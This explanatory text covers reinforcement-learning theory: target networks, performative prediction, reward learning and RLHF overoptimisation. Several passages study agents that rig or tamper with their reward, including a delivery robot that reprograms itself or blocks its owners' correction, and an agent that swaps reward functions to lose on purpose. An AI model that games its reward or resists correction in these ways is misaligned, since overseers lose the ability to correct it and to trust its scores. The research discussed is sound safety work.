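Yet systems that combine all three ingredients can work well. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a deep Q-network to play 49 Atari games from screen pixels and the game score, with the same architecture and settings for every game. It beat the best earlier reinforcement-learning methods on 43 games and reached more than 75% of a professional human tester's score on 29.

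Mnih and his co-authors at Google DeepMind gave several reasons to expect instability. Successive observations resemble one another, a small change in the estimates can change the policy and therefore the data, and the estimates are correlated with their own targets. They used experience replay against the first two problems: the system stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them. Against the third they used a target network. The training target is

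r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

where θ⁻ is an older copy of the network's weights. The system trains the current network, usually called the online network, for a set number of updates and then copies its weights into θ⁻. The estimate inside the target does not move between copies, much as cascade-correlation held its hidden units fixed.

Other systems use soft copying, which moves the target network a small fraction τ of the way towards the online network at every update:

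θ⁻ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ⁻

The target network is then a running average of past weights. With τ = 0.01, about half of that average comes from the latest 69 updates.

Mnih and colleagues reported that performance fell when they disabled replay or the target network. Course slides from Duke University (2025) reproduce the scores from a presentation by David Silver, one of the network's developers:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
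|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |

The target network improved every score here, but replay usually mattered more. In Breakout, adding a target network to a system with replay raised the score by about a third, while adding replay to a system with a target network multiplied it by about 30. Game scores don't show why a component helped. A system without a target network may have diverged or only learned more slowly.

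Outright divergence seems to be uncommon in practice. Fu and colleagues observed it in 0.9% of their experiments, and they cite concurrent work by van Hasselt and others that rarely found unbounded divergence in variants of the deep Q-network on Atari games. Fu and colleagues also found that approximation caused few problems when the network was large. A large network can fit its targets almost perfectly, which makes it more like a lookup table. In the two-state example, a single weight determines both estimates, so they cannot be adjusted independently.

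### Freezing the target in the two-state example

Suppose the learner keeps a frozen copy w⁻ of its weight and trains only on the outward step. The target stays at 2γw⁻ until the next refresh, which copies w into w⁻. If the learner fits the target completely before each refresh, w grows by a factor of 2γ from one refresh to the next. With γ = 0.99, w goes from 10 to 19.8, then 39.2, then 77.6, and continues to grow without limit.

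If the learner makes only K updates between refreshes, each refresh multiplies w by

1 + (2γ − 1)(1 − (1 − α)^K)

For every K, this is above 1 if γ is above 0.5 and below 1 if γ is below 0.5. Soft copying has the same threshold. The table shows w after 100 updates, starting from w = 10 with α = 0.1.

| Updates between refreshes | w with γ = 0.99 | w with γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no freezing) | about 115,000 | 0.06 |
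| 10 | about 1,390 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 5.0 |

Freezing slows the learner in both columns. With γ = 0.99, it delays the divergence, and someone who watched only the first 100 updates could mistake the delay for stability. The learner with γ = 0.25 converges with or without freezing, but takes longer with it.

van der Werf, Rozada and Marques (2026), in *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping*, prove a more general version of this threshold. With the target frozen, let each update shrink the distance between any two starting points to at most a fraction q. Let L be the most that an update's result can change when the frozen copy changes by one unit. If noise is absent, their proof of convergence requires L to be below 1 − q, and this requirement is the same for every K. In the two-state example q is 1 − α and L is 2γα, so the requirement is again that 2γ be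 below 1. Noise makes the requirement stricter.

### Where freezing does help

The condition in van der Werf and colleagues is sufficient for convergence but not always necessary. A learner with more than one weight can fail the condition and still converge if it freezes its target for long enough.

Suppose the estimates for states A and B are separate weights, u and v. Both states lead to a state C, and the estimate for C works out, after discounting, at 2(u − v). All rewards are 0, and the data contain no steps out of C. A appears in the data ten times as often as B, so the average updates are

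u ← u + 0.1(2(u − v) − u)

v ← v + 0.01(2(u − v) − v)

Without freezing, these updates diverge. Starting from u = 1 and v = 0, u reaches about 339 after 100 updates. If the learner instead fits both weights completely to a frozen copy, they become equal because they share a target. The target is then 0 at the next refresh, and another complete fit brings both weights to 0, the correct value.

The unfrozen learner fails because u moves ten times as fast as v. An increase in u raises the shared target, and v responds too slowly to bring it back down. Freezing the target gives v time to catch up, but only if the interval between refreshes is long enough. In this example, the learner still diverges with a refresh every 50 updates but converges with one every 100.

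In *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, target updates stabilize Q-learning with linear estimates and a constant step size. Q-learning is harder to analyse because the best next action can change as the weights change, so different updates can multiply the error by different matrices. Lee uses the joint spectral radius, which is the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of these matrices can produce. If this rate is below 1 for complete fitting and the step size is small enough, every sufficiently long refresh interval stabilizes learning, as does every sufficiently small soft-copying rate. Without sampling noise, the weights then converge exactly.

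Lee's guarantee is conditional and does not apply to the two-state example with γ = 0.99, where even complete fitting multiplies the error by 1.98. Stability with complete fitting does not imply stability without freezing, or the reverse, and neither is enough to establish what happens at intermediate intervals.

Fellows and colleagues showed that target networks do not improve long-run convergence if the step size shrinks towards zero, as in the classical proofs. For any fixed interval K, the K updates between refreshes eventually become so small that together they amount to one small ordinary update. In the example with u and v, refreshing after every 100 updates would then stop working. A target network can make an unstable update stable if the steps do not shrink to zero, as in most practical systems. Fellows and colleagues extended this result to neural networks and off-policy data,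 under regularity conditions, with a well-chosen interval and, in general, with regularisation, an added penalty that restrains the weights.

### How long to freeze

Even with a lookup table, where convergence is not in doubt, the refresh interval affects how quickly and accurately the agent learns. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, treat each frozen period as an attempt to carry out one Bellman update from noisy samples. If E is the largest error in the table before the period and η is the expected error of the attempt, the expected error afterwards is at most

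γE + η

Suppose γ = 0.9 and η = 1. If E is 100, the bound falls to 91. A perfect fit would lower it to 90, so greater accuracy would hardly help. If E is 10, the bound stays at 10, and progress is no longer guaranteed. Short frozen periods are therefore good enough early on, but the learner needs more accurate fits as it approaches the answer.

Weissmann and colleagues derive a schedule in which each frozen period is γ^(−2/3) times as long as the last. The length doubles about every ten refreshes when γ = 0.9 and about every 103 when γ = 0.99. In their worst-case bounds, the best constant interval needs more samples than this schedule by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

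That theoretical saving is small, but the difference was clearer in their experiments. They tested a grid-world problem with a lookup table and the game Lunar Lander with a deep Q-network. With short constant intervals, learning sometimes failed entirely. With medium ones it was fast but then stopped improving, and with long ones it was slow but succeeded. Lengthening the intervals during training made learning more stable, which helped runs that began with short intervals and did not harm those that began with long ones.

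van der Werf and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, since in their bound the final error does not depend on K. The difference comes from the step size. They keep it constant, so the latest samples always contribute the same amount of noise, however long the target stays frozen. Weissmann and colleagues shrink the step within each frozen period, so a longer period averages over more samples. Freezing for longer therefore improves accuracy only if the learner uses the extra time to average out noise.

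When the interval between refreshes is long, the target goes out of date. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in deep Q-networks playing four simplified Atari games. They compared the online network's weights at various moments with the target network's weights after its next refresh. In 97.8% of these snapshots, the online network was closer to the next target network than the current target network was. On average it was about a third closer. Some of this is unavoidable, because the next target network is a copy of the online network at the time of the refresh.

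An outdated target can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the frozen network gives a target of 4, and the online network would give 6. The update lowers the estimate, and the learner will probably have to raise it again after the frozen network is refreshed. Pleiss and colleagues' method draws more stored transitions than it needs and trains on those where the two networks' targets agree most closely. The frozen network still supplies the training target, which preserves its stabilising effect.

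Choosing transitions by agreement raised the median peak score on a set of ten Atari games by 38% and added less than 4% to the running time. The gain suggests that outdated targets had been limiting the agents' scores, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because the method also changes which experiences the agent learns from.

### Where the learner ends up

If a learner with a target network converges, the frozen copy and the online network end up with the same weights. Copying one into the other then changes nothing, so the refresh interval, K, cannot affect where the learner settles. Van der Werf and colleagues prove for their setting that the fixed point is the same for every K. Freezing can still affect how the weights change during training and determine whether the learner converges.

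The estimates may settle at values that differ from the true ones. In the earlier example of two states with estimates w and 2w, suppose the outward step earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.5. The true values are then 1.33 for state 1 and 0.67 for state 2. No single w gives both, and the least-squares fit is w = 0.53. Temporal-difference learning that trains equally on both steps settles at w = 0.33, which makes the estimate for state 2 exactly right but the estimate for state 1 only a quarter of the true value. Complete fitting to a frozen copy also settles at 0.33.

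Fu and colleagues found the same kind of gap in networks, using problems small enough to calculate the true values. Even without sampling noise, bootstrapping often led small networks to estimates significantly worse than the best ones they could have represented.

Regularisation, by contrast, can change the destination. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, study networks with one hidden layer and, in effect, infinitely many hidden units. They add random noise to the updates and a penalty on large weights. If the target were frozen, these additions would make the network relax towards a unique best fit at a rate of at least ρτ, where τ is the noise level and ρ depends on the shape of the problem. Since the target actually moves with the network, they compare this rate with a constant L that measures the target's sensitivity. If ρτ is greater than L,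 the gap between the network's regularised loss and the lowest loss possible for the current target shrinks at least as fast as

e^(−2(ρτ − L)t)

When the target moves, the best fit moves by at most L/ρτ times as much. That ratio is below 1, so the network converges to a single fixed point. Here again, the requirement is that each move by the learner shifts the target by less than the learner moved.

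The cost is a bias in the estimates, which Settai and colleagues bound. If the data come from the policy under evaluation and some network of this kind represents the true values exactly, the root-mean-square error at the fixed point is at most

√(τD/(1 − γ))

where D measures how far that network's weights are from the pattern the regularisation favours. With D fixed, four times the noise doubles the bound. If no such network exists, a further term multiplies the best achievable error by (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 199 when γ is 0.99. These are upper limits, and actual errors may be much smaller.

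Settai and colleagues extend the convergence result to soft Q-learning with off-policy data. Their bound on the bias requires every state-action pair to have some chance of appearing in the data. The two-state example shows why. If the outward step has a reward of −0.98, the return step has a reward of 1.01, and γ = 0.99, the true values are exactly 1 and 2, so w should be 1. A learner that trains only on the outward step still diverges from almost every starting point, but subtracting a penalty of 2αw at each update makes it converge to w = −0.96. Both estimates then have the wrong sign, and the data contain no return steps that could reveal the mistake.

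These proofs assume infinitely wide networks, continuous time and updates without sampling error. Settai and colleagues also trained finite networks on two simplified Atari games. In Asterix, the squared gap between the estimates and their targets fell and then rose, and regularisation suppressed the rise. In Breakout, training was already stable and regularisation helped less. The added noise made only a modest difference beyond the weight penalty. The experiments do not directly test the condition because the researchers did not measure ρ or L.

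The quantity they plotted is also the gap between the learner and its own target, which can be zero when the estimates are badly wrong, as in the two-state example with no rewards and γ = 0.5. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement-learning algorithms can settle on poor policies without any sign of it and that they lack global convergence guarantees outside lookup tables. A more reliable check is to run the policy from many starting states and compare the value estimates with the total discounted reward it earns from each. Those totals take longer to collect and vary from run to run, but for a given policy they do not depend on the learner's estimates.

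## Two accounts from 2020: data that respond to the model, and rewards the agent can steer

Temporal-difference learners change their own targets, but their rewards come from a fixed environment. Two papers from 2020 study learners that also change the world outside them. In one, a predictive model changes the data on which its successors will train. In the other, an agent learns its reward function while acting, and its actions affect which reward function it learns.

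### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that considers a loan applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast invalidates itself by changing what people do. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose the outcome depends continuously on the prediction, and both lie between 0 and 1. The graph of outcome against prediction then runs from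 the left side of a square to the right side without a break, so it must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the prediction. Such a prediction is called a fixed point. The argument proves that one exists, but it doesn't show how to find it or whether it is desirable.

Perdomo and colleagues extended this idea from a single forecast to a trained model with parameters θ. Their central device is the distribution map, D, which assigns to each model the distribution of data that would follow from deploying it. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the problem reduces to ordinary machine learning. With ℓ(z; θ) as the loss of model θ on a data point z, a model is stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data it produces:

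θ_S minimises, over θ, the average of ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from D(θ_S)

A model is optimal if its loss after deployment is the lowest that any model could achieve:

θ_O minimises, over θ, the average of ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from D(θ)

Stability judges every candidate model on the same data, while optimality judges each candidate on the data it would produce itself. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, this makes stability much easier to check. An institution can collect data after deployment, retrain, and see whether it gets the same model back. To check that a model is optimal, it would need to know how people would respond to every other model.

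### When retraining settles

Institutions usually deal with changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues analyse an idealised version, in which the learner deploys a model, observes all the resulting data, fits the best model to them and deploys that one. Each round is a complete fit to a frozen target. Whether the process settles depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move. If two models differ by one unit, their data distributions differ by at most ε, measured as the least average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
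- The smoothness β limits how strongly the data affect the model. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β.
- The strong convexity m is the least curvature of the loss as θ varies. The larger it is, the less a given change in slope moves the best fit.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/m. If ε is below m/β, there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it.

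An example from Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, turns this condition into the scalar model. Every data point lies at z = 1 + εθ, and the loss is −βzθ + (m/2)θ². For fixed data, the slope of the loss is −βz + mθ, which is zero at θ = βz/m. Substituting for z gives the target:

g = β/m + (εβ/m)θ

The target sensitivity b is therefore εβ/m, so the condition ε < m/β is equivalent to the scalar model's requirement that b < 1.

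In other problems, εβ/m is only an upper limit on how strongly the target responds, and the real response can be much weaker. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated a bank that scores 18,357 people from a real credit dataset. The simulated applicants could alter three of their ten recorded features to get a better score. Convergence was guaranteed only for a sensitivity below about 0.011, but full retraining still converged at 100.

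The same simulation compared releasing a new model after every data point with training on many points before each release. Delaying release keeps the data distribution fixed while the bank trains the next model, much as a target network keeps a value estimate fixed. In both this simulation and a simpler test, immediate release worked better when the sensitivity was low, and delayed release worked better when it was high. Both methods are guaranteed to converge when the sensitivity is below m/β.

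As in the scalar model, a learner that converges may still end up far from where it would have settled without its own influence. If an average is 10 without that influence, and publishing an estimate θ changes it to 10 + 0.9θ, the stable estimate is 100. That estimate is accurate because publishing it raises the average to 100.

### When no single model will do

Some problems have no stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, with loss (z − θ)². The outcome z is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 if it is above. A learner that starts at 0 observes a 1, retrains to 1, observes a 0 and retrains to 0. It alternates forever, and each model it deploys has the maximum loss of 1.

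The optimal prediction is ½, with a loss of ¼. It isn't stable, because the outcome that follows it is either 0 or 1, and retraining moves the prediction to that outcome. The 1954 argument does not apply because the outcome jumps as the prediction changes, so no prediction equals the outcome it produces.

Such jumps occur when institutions act on cutoffs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Data from Wisconsin public schools show a jump in graduation at the cutoff.

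Even when a stable model exists, finding it may be infeasible. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when εβ/m can be slightly above 1. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient method for solving all of them. The best-known hard problem in the class is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The result holds even when the loss is squared and the data respond linearly to the model.

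With one parameter, the problem is easy to solve directly. The equation x = 1 + 1.1x gives −10, even though retraining moves away from that answer. The hard cases have many parameters, each confined to a range such as 0 to 1, and a solver has to work out which of them belong at the ends of their ranges. The change from easy to hard is abrupt, since for an error tolerance of 0.001 the proof already covers problems in which εβ/m is no higher than about 1.07. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out easy cases far above the limit, such as the simulated bank.

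Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the learner choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. To find a stable mixture, they use a no-regret algorithm, a standard tool from online learning. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. The algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero. Gradient descent meets this condition if the loss is convex and the step sizes shrink suitably.

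The theorem covers any deterministic no-regret algorithm. If the learner picks uniformly at random from the T models the algorithm produced, the resulting mixture is stable to within the regret divided by T, on average over the sampled data. This holds however large the sensitivity is, even if the distribution map has jumps.

The proof is short because no-regret guarantees already hold against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the data. People who react to a model cannot make the learner's task harder than that adversary could. The rest of the proof shows that the differences between the sampled data and the distribution they come from average out.

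In the threshold example, the learner can stop alternating by retraining on the whole history instead of only the latest data. Its prediction is then the average of all past outcomes. If a prediction of exactly ½ produces a 1, the predictions run 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and so on, getting closer to ½. The learner's average loss is higher than that of the best single prediction on the same data by 0.24 after 8 rounds and by 0.025 after 100.

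The theorem extends to several learners whose models jointly determine the data, such as competing navigation apps. An earlier convergence result required the squares of the learners' individual ratios εβ/m to add up to less than 1. Three learners with a ratio of 0.6 each do not meet this condition, although each would converge alone. The no-regret result has no such limit, but under it the institution does not end up with one settled model, and the prediction that a particular student receives depends partly on chance.

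### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Stability only requires that a model do at least as well as its alternatives on the data that the model itself has produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference between stable and optimal models. A feature x is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the actual probability of heads is ½ + (μ + εθ)x. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. When x is 1, the stable model predicts heads 75% of the time and is exactly right. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because the higher prediction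 raises the actual chance of heads, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the model to the current data, from steering, which changes the data so that they are easier to predict. In the coin example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the loss on the current data by 0.007, but the data then shift in response, which lowers the loss by 0.011. Ordinary retraining never accepts the initial increase because it minimizes loss on the existing data.

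Retraining can even lead from the best model to the worst. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the data lie at z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (m/2)θ². Once deployed, model θ therefore has loss (m/2 − εβ)θ². If ε lies between m/(2β) and m/β, retraining converges to θ = 0, where this loss is highest.

Take β = m = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −10 to 10. A learner that starts at θ = 10 has a loss of −25, the lowest available. Its data lie at 7.5, and on those data a model with θ = 7.5 would have a loss of −28.1, so retraining looks like an improvement. But deploying the new model moves the data to 5.6 and raises the actual loss to −14.1. The same thing happens in every later round, so the learner approaches the worst model even though each step lowers the loss on the latest data.

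Stable and optimal models can also be close together. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between them by 2Lε/m, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Miller and colleagues point out that L is often so large that the bound is useless, as in their example.

A bad model can also be well calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learner can efficiently find calibrated predictions no matter how outcomes respond to them. It also proves that predictions can satisfy a much stricter version of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes and having the highest possible loss.

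Both can happen if an event always occurs with exactly the probability that the model announces. A forecast of ½ for everyone is then perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is larger than for any other forecast, because a forecast of p has an average squared error of p(1 − p). This setup is the scalar model's case of a = 0 and b = 1.

A forecast of either 0 or 1 would remove the error entirely, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. If the event is a loan default, however, forecasting 1 for everyone makes everyone default. Perdomo notes that the loss function can instead reward particular outcomes, but then someone has to decide which outcomes are good before asking which model is best.

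### Which parent to ask

Retraining does not account for the learner's influence on its data, but an agent that plans ahead does. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when that influence extends to the agent's own reward function. Designers have good reasons to let an agent learn its rewards from people, since rewards are hard to write down and feedback allows corrections. But if the agent learns and acts at the same time, it can get more reward by changing what people tell it. Reward learning is influenceable when the agent's actions can affect which reward function it learns.

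The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is the easier goal, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". How much the choice of parent matters depends on what the child believes about the parents' answers.

| The child's belief | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Type of learning process |
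|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | ½ | ½ | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | ½ | ½ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the first row, the right career is already a fact about the world, and asking either parent reveals it. A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is. The agent's actions can then provide evidence about the environment but cannot change the answer.

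In the second row, the parents disagree in half of the possible worlds, and there the child's choice of parent determines the career. But the child can't tell in advance which parent would give which answer, so it expects 5.5 whichever parent it asks. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function, the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions, is the same whatever the agent does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the second row shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

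In the third row, the child chooses its own career by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks the mother because that yields a reward of 10 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this isn't really learning.

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose something that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother earns the child 1 less than asking the father under both reward functions, with 9 rather than 10 by the banker's standard and 0 rather than 1 by the doctor's. Asking the father leads to the doctor's standard and a reward of 1, while asking the mother leads to the banker's standard and a reward of 9, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice, while every riggable process would lead to one after some relabelling of its reward functions.

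An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, one for a white win and one for a black win, without changing which side it will play. Each reward function still has a probability of ½, so the process is unriggable, but after the swap the agent gets its reward when its opponent wins. Against an equal opponent it might win about half its games, but it can lose almost all of them on purpose, so it makes the swap.

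### Fixing the answer without asking

*Pitfalls* proposes basing the reward function on what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a message in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written there an hour ago can't change its goal, but one told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the message itself. The agent loses this influence if it is told to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched it on. It can still write a message, but it learns nothing from that message about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

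The designers choose a default policy. For each possible environment, they calculate how likely the original learning process would have been to produce each reward function if the agent had followed that policy. The new process uses these probabilities, which depend only on the environment, so it is uninfluenceable even if the original was riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid with money to the north of the agent, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. A standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it visits, and until then it values the two careers equally. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to visit the mother, so its correct reward function is the one for the career she would name. The table shows the reward each agent gets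 with the best policy it learns, next to the reward the standard agent credits to itself.

| What the agents know at the start | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
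| The parents agree on one of the two | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it already knows, because the banker's reward function takes effect only once the agent hears that answer. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids both and goes straight for the money. It calculates its reward as 4.9, which is half of 10 minus the penalty for one step, but the correct reward function gives it nothing for the money. Someone who saw only the agent's own figures would conclude that the standard agent was doing far better than the counterfactual one.

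In the third case, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. Its true score is low only because the experiment treats the mother's answer as correct. Someone who trusted the father would score the two agents differently. The counterfactual method keeps whatever answer the default policy would have produced, whether or not that answer is right.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a concern for reward models that developers retrain during training. To rule out influence, designers would have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They would also lose some of the freedom to correct mistakes later, which was a reason to learn the reward function in the first place.

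### Judging future plans by the current reward function

An agent might also change the program that computes its reward, instead of changing the human answers behind it. OpenAI reported that some of its agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) discusses a remedy called current-reward-function optimisation. The agent predicts the results of each plan, including any change to its reward function, but scores them all with its current reward function.

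Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers, and could reprogram itself to get 100 a day for standing still. An agent that maximises future reward signals would reprogram itself. If the robot instead scores both options by its current reward function, standing still is worth nothing, so it keeps delivering parcels.

The same rule can make the robot resist correction. Suppose it delivers one parcel a day for ten days, and its owners plan to give it a different job after day five. It could spend one day blocking the change. If it expects to follow the new reward function after the change, it predicts five parcels without blocking and nine with it, so it blocks the change. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that ignores this future change in its own behaviour and plans as if it will deliver for all ten days. Blocking would then seem to reduce its deliveries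 from ten to nine, so it lets the owners proceed.

The variant has no incentive to tamper or resist, but it plans badly around changes it could have foreseen. For example, it may start a ten-day job on day four and abandon it on day five. The rule also needs an adequate initial reward function. In the grid experiment, the agent starts by valuing the two careers equally. If it judged every plan by that mixture, the money would be worth 5 and the stethoscope 0.5, so it would take the money without asking anyone. It would have no reason to seek or manipulate its parents' answers.

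### People whose preferences the system changes

The child's parents have fixed opinions, but real people's preferences change, sometimes because of the system that is learning them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by treating a person's reward function as part of the world that an AI system can affect. A recommendation system, for example, can raise its measured success by finding what people like or by changing it, much as a predictive model can lower its loss by learning the data or by steering them.

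It is then unclear which preferences the system should serve. Suppose a reader values a day of careful news at 3 and a day of outrage at 2, but after a month of outrage values them at 1 and 5. A system that supplied the outrage did well by the reader's later preferences, because it now provides days worth 5, but by the earlier preferences it replaced days worth 3 with days worth 2.

Using the earlier preferences would prevent this manipulation, but it would also rule out much of what people value in education. Someone might value an evening of television at 3 and an evening of piano practice at 1, but value the piano practice at 6 after a year of lessons. The lessons were a waste of time if judged by the earlier preferences. The figures follow the same pattern as in the news example, although most people would welcome the change in taste for piano and object to the change in the news example.

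The main objection to treating all influence as a fault is that teachers, doctors and friends also change what people want, and people often seek them out for that reason. A system that avoided every such effect might have to withhold information or refuse to help. The counterfactual remedy suggests measuring people by the preferences they would have had without the system, but this treats whatever would have happened anyway as legitimate, including the influence of advertisers and other recommendation systems.

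Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change. Each one either allowed influence that seems undesirable or made the system too cautious, and they concluded that there may be no straightforward solution. Whether a change was legitimate seems to depend on how it came about, for example whether the person understood it and could have refused. Comparing preferences before and after the change doesn't show how it happened.

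## Reward models retrained during training, 2022 to 2026

Developers of AI assistants train a reward model on people's judgments of answers, then train a language model to earn high reward from it. As the language model changes, it writes answers unlike the ones people judged, and the reward model becomes a poorer guide to what people want. Since 2022, developers have often responded by retraining the reward model while the language model is still being trained. This deliberately makes the target depend on what the language model has learned to write.

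### From preferences to a policy

The basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. A language model first writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, to reproduce those choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two answers, the standard formula puts the probability that people prefer A at

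1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points a 95% chance. In the last step, the language model acts as the policy and answers new prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. No people check the new answers during this step.

A frozen reward model is reliable only for the kind of answer in its training data, and training the policy moves its answers away from that data. Suppose the quality of an answer x hundred words long is 6x − x², which peaks at 9 for a 300-word answer. If people have compared only answers of about 100 words, the reward model learns that each extra hundred words adds about 4 points. If the policy follows this rule and writes a 600-word answer, the predicted quality is 25 and the actual quality is 0.

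Collecting new comparisons during training would correct the mistake. When answers were around 200 words long, people would value another hundred words at about 2 points. Around 300 words they would be indifferent to added length, and around 400 they would prefer shorter answers, so a retrained reward model would push the policy back toward shorter answers.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that their reward models were poorly calibrated for high-scoring answers, which they attributed to a lack of such answers in the data. They therefore collected comparisons of their latest policies' answers and retrained both the reward model and the policy roughly every week.

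### How much refreshing should help

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the reward model is not retrained as the policy learns. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies. The gold-standard score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation.

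They measured how far a policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy. This is the average, over the answers the trained policy gives, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. Its unit is the nat. The distance d is the square root of the divergence, and for a single frozen reward model the gold-standard score follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

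where R is the gain over the initial policy, α is a constant gain per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as the policy moves further away. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues extended the formula to k rounds, each with a new reward model. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so that each round covers d/k. One round then earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of them earn

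R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With k = 1, this is the formula for a frozen reward model. Raising k from 1 to 4 adds βd log 4, or about 1.39βd. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4.

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, one round | Gold score, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.2 | 7.1 |

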